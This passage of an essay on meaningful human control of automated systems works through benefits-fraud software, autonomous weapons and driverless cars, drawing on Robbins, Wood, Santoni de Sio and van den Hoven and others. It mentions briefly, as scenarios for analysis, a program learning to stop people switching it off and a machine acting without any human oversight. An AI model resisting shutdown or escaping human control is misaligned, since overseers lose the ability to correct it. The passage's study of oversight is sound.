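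People who work without automated systems can't predict everything either. A driver doesn't know whether a child on the pavement will run into the road, a doctor can't be sure how a patient will react to a new drug, and a commander doesn't know what the enemy will do. If control required complete prediction, none of them would control anything. Causal influence was too weak a test because every system passes it. Complete prediction is too strict to distinguish a sober driver from a drunk one, because everyone fails it.

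People need to know more in advance about a machine that runs unattended, because nobody is there to correct it as a driver corrects a car, but they don't need to know everything it will do. A family that leaves the heating on while away in January needs to know that the pipes won't freeze, but not when the boiler will fire.

### Predicting an eclipse

A person could predict everything a system will do and still have no control over it. Astronomers can predict decades ahead when a solar eclipse will happen and where people will see it, but they cannot change either.

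People can also predict what a machine will do without being able to control it. A claimant who has worked out the benefits program's cut-off score may know for certain that the program will flag her claim next month. She may also know which cut-off would spare her, but only the managers can change it. If somebody has already launched a weapon and nobody can call it back, an engineer may calculate exactly where it will land but, like the astronomer, cannot change the outcome.

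Complete prediction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. But people need some ability to predict what a system will do. If the managers had no idea whether a higher cut-off would stop more payments or fewer, they could change the number of people who lose their money, but they could not deliberately raise or lower it.

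## How much prediction is enough?

The family that leaves its heating on in January relies on a bounded prediction: as long as the gas supply holds and the weather is no colder than usual, the pipes won't freeze. The following formula summarises the idea, which several authors share, though none of them writes it this way:

P(outcome in A | conditions in C) ≥ 1 − e

C is the range of conditions in which people let the system run, A is the set of outcomes they accept, and e is the probability of failure they tolerate. As long as conditions stay within C, the probability of an outcome in A is at least 1 − e. The family might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk that a pipe will freeze in ordinary January weather.

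The formula would be true of any machine, even one that is out of control, if A contained every possible outcome. It would require complete prediction if A contained a single outcome, C covered everything that could happen, and e were zero. The theorems about programs in general do not rule out the cases between these extremes.

A bounded prediction does not by itself give people control over a system, just as predicting an eclipse does not give them control over the eclipse. They must also choose A, C and e, have evidence that the formula is true, and be able to keep the system within C and act when it leaves.

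American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, covers some of these tasks. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. They find both in the directive. It requires realistic tests of a weapon, which provide evidence about its performance. It also requires a weapon to stop or wait for further input if it cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended.

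How small e should be depends on how bad a failure is and whether anyone can put it right. The benefits agency can repay a claimant whose money it wrongly stopped, but an army cannot undo an attack on an ambulance.

### Counting the wrong flags

The managers at the benefits agency want to know how often the program is wrong. They pick 1,000 of last year's 3,600 flags at random and have investigators examine each case fully, calling employers and banks where necessary. The investigators find that 100 of the flags, or 10 per cent, were wrong.

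Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate, so the managers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program's error rate is between about 8 and 12 per cent.

The managers can also predict next month's total. If the error rate is 10 per cent, 300 flags should contain about 30 errors, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 95 per cent of months should have roughly 20 to 40. The range widens to about 18 to 42 if the managers allow for their uncertainty about the rate. If they decide to accept up to 40 wrong flags a month and the true rate is 10 per cent, the program would exceed that limit in about one month in 40, which makes e about 0.025.

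The managers still don't know which flags will be wrong, so they can't discard just those. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

### The person who is wrongly flagged

Knowing that the agency expected about 30 mistakes and made 29 doesn't help a claimant who can't pay her rent. Managers can learn from the audit how many people they will wrong, but the audit doesn't limit the harm to each person.

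The overall error rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 audited flags concerned seasonal workers, and 60 of these were wrong, compared with 40 of the other 800. The overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but 30 per cent of the flags on seasonal workers are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

Some people are also owed a reason for a decision. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019) that someone who is refused a loan deserves to know how the lender decided. He does not think a program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless needs to provide an explanation if it detects cancer better than dermatologists do. Such a program may work well precisely because it doesn't use reasons that people can put into words. The claimant is more like the loan applicant. She may be able to show that the agency misread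 her income, but only if somebody tells her that her income was the problem.

The agency could address part of her complaint by changing A. It could require that nobody lose a payment until someone has examined the case properly, instead of accepting up to 40 wrong flags. If each examination took an hour, the 300 monthly flags would take 300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees, instead of the ten hours the caseworker spends now. The program would make as many mistakes as before, but most of them would do claimants much less harm.

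### A clean record

Suppose the software company wants to know whether its program ever loses a claim. It runs 1,000 old claims through the program and none disappears. The program could still lose claims occasionally. If it lost 3 in every 1,000 on average, the chance of losing none in the test would be 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. Under the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

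The agency handles 10,000 claims a month, so a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 30 lost claims a month. To show that the program loses no more than one a month, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For dangerous machines, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. A driverless car would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone before its maker could show in this way that it causes at most one death per 100 million miles.

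### When the claimants change

Both estimates assume that future claims will resemble those in the sample. Suppose a large cannery opens and takes on seasonal workers, who soon account for half of the program's flags instead of a fifth. If the program is still wrong in 30 per cent of those flags and 5 per cent of the rest, a month's 300 flags should contain about 52 errors. The program would then exceed the limit of 40 in almost every month, even though its code had not changed.

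The clean record may also become worthless if the program receives claims unlike those it was tested on. If all 1,000 test claims came from people with one employer, the test doesn't show how the program handles claims from people with three, and the program might lose every one of those.

Robbins describes real skin-cancer programs that were trained mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients and do poorly on darker skin. A doctor who knows what the training pictures showed can test a program before using it on patients with darker skin, or use it only on fair-skinned patients.

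The agency's managers could protect themselves by counting the seasonal workers among the flagged claimants each month, without investigating individual cases. If the share rose well above a fifth, they could order a new audit or pause the program. But they would have to know that seasonal work matters. A change they didn't think to count could go unnoticed until the next audit.

### What a commander needs to know

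Commanders also have to estimate what a system will do in conditions that may change. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, lists conditions that increase people's control over any technology. The technology should be predictable within understood limits, reliable, and transparent enough for users to find out what it is doing and why. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology, and the place where it will operate. A person should start it while that information is still relevant, and somebody or something should be able to intervene in time. The list also includes accountability.

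They count failing safely as part of reliability, so that a malfunction does not become a catastrophe. Intervention need not come from a person, since another system may have to stop a machine that works faster than people can. "Timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Roff and Moyes stress that a predictable machine does not guarantee predictable results. A commander must also understand or control the surroundings. She can predict less if the weapon covers a wider area, operates for longer or works in a more complex environment. She can look at recent pictures of the whole area if the weapon searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, but if it searches a province for a week, much of what she knew at launch will be out of date before it strikes.

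The need to predict a weapon's effects is the main reason for limiting where it may operate, for how long and against which targets. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a review of official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, lists prediction and control of the context as two of five core elements of human control. Speakers on a podcast from Article 36 say that users do not need to be programmers but must understand a weapon's effects, and that states should prohibit weapons too unpredictable for users to understand in this way.

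Roff and Moyes also want to prevent armies from evading such limits by redefining what counts as an attack. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a person must judge each attack separately, and that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a human order. But the law does not specify how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long it may last. An army could describe a month-long hunt for tanks across a province as a single attack, and its commander would then make one legal judgment with very little information.

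Roff and Moyes do not say how much predictability is enough. They consider this a political choice, which different parties will make according to their interests. Tests can measure a weapon's error rate in given conditions but can't determine which error rate is acceptable.

### Envelopes

In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word more broadly for surroundings that people have adapted to a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates well because it works inside a closed box. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to distinguish a plate from a tablet computer and identify the pans it must not scrub.

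Floridi uses the idea to explain why machines succeed, while Robbins uses it to decide when they are acceptable. Robbins argues that people can have meaningful control over a machine they don't fully understand if they put it in a suitable envelope, which requires knowing its training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries. In the formula, the inputs and boundaries help to define C, and the function and outputs help to define A. The training data show where evidence from past performance is likely to apply.

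An envelope can be very wide if none of the possible outputs is harmful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can only make legal moves. Robbins observes that this would be true even if somebody fed it live pictures from security cameras around the world. A machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers needs a much narrower envelope, such as the protected arena of a televised robot-fighting show.

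Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. It can be right or wrong in only a few ways. A false alarm may send an ambulance where nobody needs one. If the program misses a cardiac arrest, he says, the patient is no worse off than without it, though this is true only if the call taker stays as alert as before. Someone can still list these possibilities and decide whether to accept them. Robbins contrasts this with a robot that examines arriving hospital patients and decides who is treated first. The robot would encounter so many different situations that nobody could easily work out how it might harm people.

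For driverless cars, his envelope would be a road without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, where signs and lane markings send signals to the cars. If building such roads is too difficult, he considers it unethical to use the cars. Bounded prediction doesn't require such roads. A maker could try to show that its car is safe enough on ordinary streets in daylight, although this would take a very large number of miles. Closing the road reduces the evidence needed, but drivers who can't afford new cars might have to use neglected roads, and Floridi warns that people may end up adapting their lives to machines.

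Robbins acknowledges that his requirements would exclude an AI with general abilities, since its inputs and tasks are unlimited. In 2019 he thought this mattered little because he didn't expect such a machine soon. It matters more now that engineers are trying to build robots for many different tasks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the more a robot can do, the more nuanced its designers' notion of safety must be, and that they can't wait until they have built the robot to address safety.

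### Fewer possibilities

Designers can also restrict which parts of a system can change through learning or planning. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou argue that this is not hard to do. For example, a car's navigation program may learn where traffic is heavy without changing its road map or how it picks a route. Neither the map nor the traffic data directly controls whether the car moves.

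According to Bryson and Theodorou, limiting what a system can learn makes it more efficient as well as safer, because it has fewer possibilities to search. They point to similar limits in animals. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to escape a shock, but not to flap for food or peck to avoid a shock. A chess program has no representation of a power switch, so however much it learns about chess, it will not learn to stop people from switching it off.

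This works if the designers know in advance what the system needs to learn. The navigation program's task is narrow enough for that. It would be much harder to know for an AI agent that can write programs and use other people's software.

In his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason why narrowing the conditions makes control easier. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator (anything meant to keep an outcome steady) cannot cope with many kinds of disturbance if it has few responses. The Cybernetics Society quotes his short version of the law, "only variety can destroy variety", where variety is the number of different states a thing can be in.

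In the simplest case, each response gives a different result for each disturbance. A regulator with three responses to nine possible disturbances must then allow at least three different outcomes. If somebody prevents six of the disturbances, three responses may be enough to produce the same outcome every time.

A boiler has two responses, on and off. It can hold a room near 20 degrees when it is colder outside, but in a heatwave neither response helps. The owner can add a response by installing air conditioning, or remove the disturbance by using the room only in winter. The benefits caseworker also has two responses, confirming a flag or refusing it. She could cope with more kinds of mistake if she could also correct a figure or telephone the claimant. The agency could instead prevent some mistakes by rewriting the form so that nobody enters a monthly income in the box for weekly income.

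The law has exceptions. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that buffering can reduce variety without a matching response, as when a thick wall keeps a room cool. It also describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poison in complicated surroundings. A system may therefore need fewer responses than the law suggests, but somebody should test this before relying on it.

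### Limits set before the launch

A limit on a weapon's range or hours works even if nobody is watching the weapon. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, concludes that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or recall once it is on its way. They control it by deciding beforehand what it can do, where and when it will operate, and what will count as a target.

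Some of the limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits come from choosing where and when to use the weapon. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields.

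She can also set the weapon's rules for selecting targets. She might require all its sensors to agree, add a camera, or load a list of markings it must not attack. If the ground is so soft that tanks cause little vibration, she might switch off the vibration sensor, since otherwise the weapon would find no targets. Each choice narrows what the weapon may do.

Wood, using Sean Welsh's terms, distinguishes the policy loop, in which people set the rules, from the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Otherwise, he argues, armies could not acceptably plant anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery. He calls a demand for direct control over every attack a ban in disguise, and notes that it would rule out existing anti-missile systems that few people object to. The British training card *What does "Meaningful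 Human Control" mean?* makes the related point that someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away before it hits is still responsible for the broken glass.

Roff and Moyes would not accept a weapon that moves from attack to attack on its own. In practice they may disagree with Wood less than it seems, because he also thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time. His argument assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that continue to learn after launch.

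Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload their will. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do this. The weapon carries out a decision he has made. But an analyst who simply accepts the targets a program recommends is no longer exercising his own judgment, even though nothing happens without his approval. Wood does not think every such program has this effect, since the program's design and the analyst's training make a difference.

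By Wood's distinction, the caseworker who confirms flags after two minutes may have less control than her position in the loop suggests. A manager who sets strict limits on the program and then lets it run might have more. The distinction is useful because it depends on who makes the decision, rather than on whether someone confirms it at the end.

Wood is less convincing about how much a person must be able to predict. He says that a system is under meaningful control if its user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and can narrow the possible outcomes. But he also says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is just using it negligently. The man controls whether the gun fires, but he has no good evidence about where the bullets will land. If meaningful control requires being able to narrow the possible outcomes, he lacks it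 over where they land, which is what matters to the people below.

### News that arrives too late

Wood rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons. He imagines a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day it cools the office because she is wearing a thick sweater, although she is expecting a colleague who could get ill from the cold. Wood says she controls the thermostat, even if she can adjust it only in the early morning, and has simply failed to consider her colleague.

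In that example she could have known about the visit when she set the thermostat. If the colleague rang at noon to say he was coming, she would have a reason to warm the room but no way to do it. The main objection to controlling a system through limits set in advance is that they cannot provide for a case nobody foresaw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that autonomous weapons are not flexible enough to adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Suppose the commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon out at night to spare the farmers, but shelling that evening has buried a family in their house and a neighbour is digging them out with a bulldozer. The weapon detects a loud, heavy vehicle in the permitted area at the permitted time, so it could attack the bulldozer.

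Wood replies that every weapon carries such a risk. A civilian may step into the path of a bullet after a soldier fires it, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be certain who is inside. People control the actions and processes they start, but never all of the results. Commanders must weigh the risk before they act, and Wood expects them to take more precautions as the distance and delay increase.

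This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. But a bullet is in the air for about a second, while the anti-tank weapon may search all night, leaving far more time for something to change. The commander also needs some idea of how often the unexpected will happen. She can learn this from tests for the kinds of situation they included, but the rule of three gives no estimate for kinds they left out. And an enemy who learns the weapon's limits has a reason to exploit them, for example by hiding tanks among farm vehicles.

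Requiring the weapon to stop when conditions change helps only if the weapon can detect the change. This one cannot distinguish a bulldozer from a tank, which is why the commander restricted it to nighttime. She would have to send someone to watch the area with a way to stop the weapon, or keep its mission so short that what she knew at launch is still likely to be true when it strikes.

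## How can a system follow human reasons when no one is steering it?

If the commander had known about the man on the bulldozer, she would have called off the attack. She had a strong reason to spare him, but the weapon could not respond to it. A weapon that could tell a bulldozer from a tank would have spared him even while she slept, following her reasons with no one steering it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account of meaningful human control on this possibility, starting from a theory about how people control their own actions.

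### Guidance control

The theory comes from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argue that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she has guidance control over it. This requires that the process leading to the act respond moderately well to reasons and be her own. They call this process a mechanism, and it may be anything from careful thought to a craving.

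*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that, under the first condition, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on some reasons in at least some circumstances. The standard for acting is lower because otherwise nobody would be responsible for ignoring a good reason. Suppose a man owes his sister money and knows he ought to repay her, but spends the money on a holiday. If she had been about to lose her home, he would have paid. His way of deciding can therefore respond to reasons, and he is responsible for ignoring this one. The agoraphobic man who stays indoors differs because even a very strong reason may not get him to go out.

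What the brother would have done in the other situation matters only as evidence of how he actually decides. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that he could have brought that situation about. Similarly, a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody has put it in water.

The second condition, ownership, requires the person to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must understand that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for the effects, and she must base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition. He knows the coin is random and chose to rely on it, so he can't blame the coin. A man brainwashed by a cult may still respond to reasons, but they are the cult's reasons, and he has grounds to reject the way he now decides.

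### From one mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is mainly about what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by drawing on philosophers, such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a person's thinking can include things outside her head. If a notebook can be part of how someone remembers, a weapon or a benefits program can be part of how people act. The mechanism that must respond to reasons then consists of the people, the software, and the screens and forms that connect them.

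No single part of this larger mechanism has to respond to every reason. At the benefits agency, the program could check incomes while the caseworker considered illness or bereavement, so the program would not need general moral understanding. As with Robbins's envelopes, designers can also change the surroundings so that difficult situations don't arise, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes.

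A person who notices a reason can usually take it into account when she decides, because the same mind does both. In an organisation, however, one part may have the information while another part acts. A nurse may know that a claimant is unconscious while a program in another building stops the claimant's payments. For the larger mechanism to respond to a reason, somebody or something has to carry the information between those parts.

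Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their first condition for meaningful human control "tracking". It requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate a person from the final effects. The system must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", so a system that just happens to behave well does not meet the condition.

### Nozick's conditionals

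The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as a true belief that the believer has good grounds for. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have such a belief without having knowledge.

In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. When he comes back, Federer is serving for the match, so the viewer switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he didn't know who had won.

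According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition, since he would have believed that Federer had won even if Federer had gone on to lose.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two conditions to machines. Suppose an officer uses a sensor system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks this fact if both of the following are true:

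- If there were no children there, the system would not report any (¬P □→ ¬R).
- If there were children there, the system would report them (P □→ R).

Here P stands for "there are children there" and R for "the system reports children". The sign ¬ means "not", and the arrow with a box means "if this were so, that would be so".

The box makes a practical difference. In elementary logic, a plain "if P, then R" is true whenever P is false. A broken sensor that always reports an empty street satisfies the plain versions of both conditions when the street is empty. But it fails the second of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, because it would still report an empty street if children were playing there.

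Real sensors sometimes make mistakes, and the two philosophers allow systems that work with probabilities. They say people must set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system has to respond, and that this threshold depends on the setting. A robot that helps patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop.

Tracking can also depend on who is using the device. In one imagined example, a fuel gauge always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is in the tank. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, because they can work out the true level, but not for a new crew that doesn't know about it.

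The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as to the facts, so that if those reasons were different, it would behave differently. In one of the philosophers' variations, the people near the target are young men carrying explosives, whom the officer might lawfully attack, instead of children. Her reasons would then change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. A weapon with perfect sensors that fires whether or not children are present tracks the facts but not the reasons, while one with a strict rule to spare children cannot apply it if it has no means of detecting them.

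### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give right answers while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classifies new pictures without a mistake. However, it relies only on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would therefore classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

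The case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, but the original experiment was different. The researchers deliberately trained a bad program, using 20 pictures chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the program labelled a picture "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers knew about the flaw and wanted to find out whether other people would notice it, so the case doesn't show engineers discovering a hidden flaw in a program that had seemed perfect.

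The researchers showed 27 people ten of the program's answers. Two were wrong, one about a wolf without snow and one about a husky in the snow. Ten of the 27 people trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them explanations of individual answers, which revealed that the program had relied on snow. After that, only three people trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and the flaw was crude, but more than a third of the people had trusted the program before they saw the explanations.

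A success rate alone cannot show what a program tracks. If every wolf in a test stands in snow and no husky does, a program that detects wolves and a program that detects snow will both score 100 per cent. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the animal and leave the background alone, or the reverse. The same kind of isolated change shows that air pressure, not a barometer's needle, causes a storm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require the program to distinguish wolves from huskies in a great variety of settings, with snow and with green vegetation. They don't say how varied the settings must be, and no tester can try them all.

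### A claimant in hospital

Suppose the benefits agency sends each claimant a form once a year, and the program flags anyone who returns it late. The law requires the agency to excuse people who were too ill to reply. One claimant is in hospital when her form is due and sends it three weeks late.

The program receives only the date the form arrived. If she had spent those weeks on holiday, its records would have been the same. The program therefore doesn't track the fact that she was in hospital, and if nobody in the process finds out, the system as a whole doesn't track it either.

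The agency could add a box to the form where claimants can report an illness. But if the program still flagged every late form, and the caseworker never saw what a sick claimant wrote in the box, her payment would stop anyway. The system would have a record of her illness but would not respond to it as a reason to excuse her.

If the caseworker sees the entry and is allowed to reject the flag because of it, the system as a whole could meet both halves of the requirement, even though the program still flags every late form. Whether it does depends on what the caseworker can do in two minutes and on whether the claimant is well enough to fill in the form. If she is still unconscious, somebody would have to telephone her family or the hospital before the agency stopped her money.

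Excusing everyone who is late would not solve the problem, because illness would still make no difference to the result. The woman in hospital would keep her payments, but so would a man who ignored the form because he had taken a well-paid job and no longer qualified.

The agency could test this with pairs of invented claims that are identical except that one claimant was in hospital. If the two claims in a pair always have the same outcome after the caseworker has seen them, the system does not respond to hospital stays.

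An ordinary audit might miss this. Suppose 60 of last year's 3,600 flags concerned people who had been in hospital, and the caseworker confirmed all 60. That averages five mistakes a month, which could fit within the agency's limit of 40. The bounded prediction would hold, even though being in hospital had not helped any of the claimants.

A caseworker with enough time and authority could also respond to reasons that nobody had listed, such as a flood that closed the post office. Fixed limits can't account for such reasons, as the example of the commander's weapon showed. But the agency bought the program to reduce the time its staff spend on claims, and it saves less time the more it relies on the caseworker to handle them.

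### Near and distant reasons

Even one person usually has several reasons for wanting a machine to do something. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale. In an example that Veluwenkamp quotes, a car steers right. The driver may want this because she intends to leave the motorway. She may intend that because she is going home, and she may want to get home so that she can go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

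A driver's intention to steer right is a near reason, since it is simple and close in time to the car's movement. Her plan for the evening is more distant, and the values and norms of her society, including its traffic laws, are more distant still. This scale depends only on the order of the reasons, so it also works for someone steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth, where the signal may take about 14 minutes to arrive.

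Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to assess dual-mode cars, which can steer themselves but expect the driver to take over when necessary. One of their cases is the 2016 crash in which a car failed to recognise a truck. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons. It steered itself when he wanted it to, and if he had pressed the brake in time, it would have stopped. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond adequately to that more distant reason. It failed to detect the truck. Nor could it detect that the driver was not going to step in, which would have given it grounds to slow down and stop at the side of the road. (Whether drivers can be expected to take over in time is a question for experiments.)

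They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more meaningful human control. A car that noticed an inattentive driver and pulled over would act more independently than the 2016 car did, but it would follow the driver's reasons better. This conflicts with the view that people lose control whenever a machine gains it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule that a car could follow, which Kozlovski (2025) discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The car should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. For example, Lucy wants to drive home herself, and her car lets her. When a wreck blocks the road and she fails to slow down, her wish to steer conflicts with her more distant plan to get home safely, so the car takes over and avoids the wreck. Another driver, John, sees the accident and wants to drive on, but his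 car stops because the law obliges drivers to help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building John's car. They say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

The rule treats the distance of a reason as if it were its importance. Taken literally, it could prevent a driver from braking for a child if braking would make her late, because her plan to be home by six is more distant than her intention to brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could repair the rule by having it ignore any plan that conflicts with a more distant norm, such as the norm against running people over. But if John were rushing his injured daughter to hospital when he passed the accident, his car would still stop unless the law made an exception for him. The scale helps a designer list the reasons a car might have to respond to, but she needs another way to decide which should take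 priority. When the reasons belong to different people, she must also decide whose reasons count.

### Reasons and mistakes

Veluwenkamp argues that "reasons" in the tracking condition could mean either motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

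People can be mistaken in this way about both near and distant reasons, so the scale doesn't remove the ambiguity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio list intentions, plans and values, which Veluwenkamp says are not strictly reasons. A designer needs to know whether a system should follow what its users intend or what they have good reason to do, because the two can conflict.

Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, and those theories must be about normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have control, but she lacks it because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

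Kozlovski objects that a machine that tracked only normative reasons would sometimes be too intrusive. Few people would mind if a car refused when someone told it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money he saved for his child's education. He has excellent reasons not to go, yet it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

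One response, which Kozlovski takes from Siebert and colleagues, is to specify in advance which moral matters a system may consider. The car could be designed to stay on the road except in an emergency, and never to evaluate its passengers' destinations. This would resolve both the flower bed and casino cases. Veluwenkamp could accept it too, because there may be a good normative reason to let adults choose where they go, even when they choose badly. The system would still track normative reasons, but only those its designers had selected.

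Veluwenkamp raises a second difficulty. Some writers on meaningful human control want the tracking condition to help identify who is responsible, on the principle that a person controls a system if it follows that person's reasons. But on some moral theories, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are the same for everyone. If the only moral reason is to make people as happy as possible, as classical utilitarians believe, then the operator and the designer have the same moral reasons. A system that followed those reasons would be following both people's equally, so nobody could tell from this which of them was responsible.

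Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the tracking condition could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on the theories of responsibility that made the condition attractive. Or they could stop using tracking to decide who is responsible, and leave that to the separate tracing condition. Veluwenkamp considers this third option the most plausible. Defenders would give up little by choosing it, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already require tracing.

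### When reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski's main objection is that a system could identify all the right reasons and still not have an answer. He uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, about a person who must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. The two careers may not be equally good for her, even though neither is better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but the raise might leave her as undecided as before. More information or faster computers would not settle the choice.

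Kozlovski calls this underdetermination and thinks it is common. He gives the example of soldiers who mutiny because of unpaid wages and poor conditions. Their commanding officer can negotiate with them or punish them, and has to weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could build a program that gave each consideration a number and recommended the response with the highest total. But no unit measures both justice and speed, so the engineers would have to make up the numbers, and the recommendation would look more exact than the reasons are.

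He also applies this criticism to the scale of reasons, since a designer might treat a reason's position on the scale as a score. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not intend this position as an absolute value, and a designer can order near and distant reasons without measuring their importance. But the order doesn't help when two reasons are equally distant, as with long-term plans for a life in law and a life in music.

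The objection is less damaging to the tracking condition itself. The condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change. It doesn't require those reasons to always single out one best act. A program advising the officer could respond to the reasons by ruling out shooting soldiers who had only asked for their wages, no longer recommending leniency if the mutineers had killed someone, and leaving several options open in between.

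Someone still has to choose among the remaining options. Kozlovski suggests that a system could detect such cases and hand them to a person, though if they are as common as he believes, it would have to do so often. Another possibility is to make a vague standard more precise, for example by defining exactly what counts as a fair punishment. He also considers the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. The would-be clarinettist can do this by deciding to be a musician. Kozlovski leaves the question of how any of these methods would fit into meaningful human control for future research.

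A machine's choice in such cases may also have effects that one person's choice does not. When a caseworker decides whether a claimant should repay a debt to the agency quickly or in small instalments, the reasons may support either option. Different caseworkers would decide differently, but a program with a default setting would treat thousands of claimants the same way. Whoever picked the default would have made the choice for all of them, perhaps without realising there was a choice to make.

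### A machine that needs nobody

The tracking condition also seems to allow human control without any humans taking part. Imagine a machine that recognises every relevant moral reason and always acts on it. Nobody supervises it, and its builders are dead. It would behave as the best human reasons require, but it would be odd to say that people controlled it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracking, a system's responsiveness to human reasons, as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. If a system's behaviour does not trace back to any human being's understanding and endorsement, it is outside meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive to reasons it may be. They compare such a system to a person who has been brainwashed or subliminally persuaded and so responds to reasons that are not his own.

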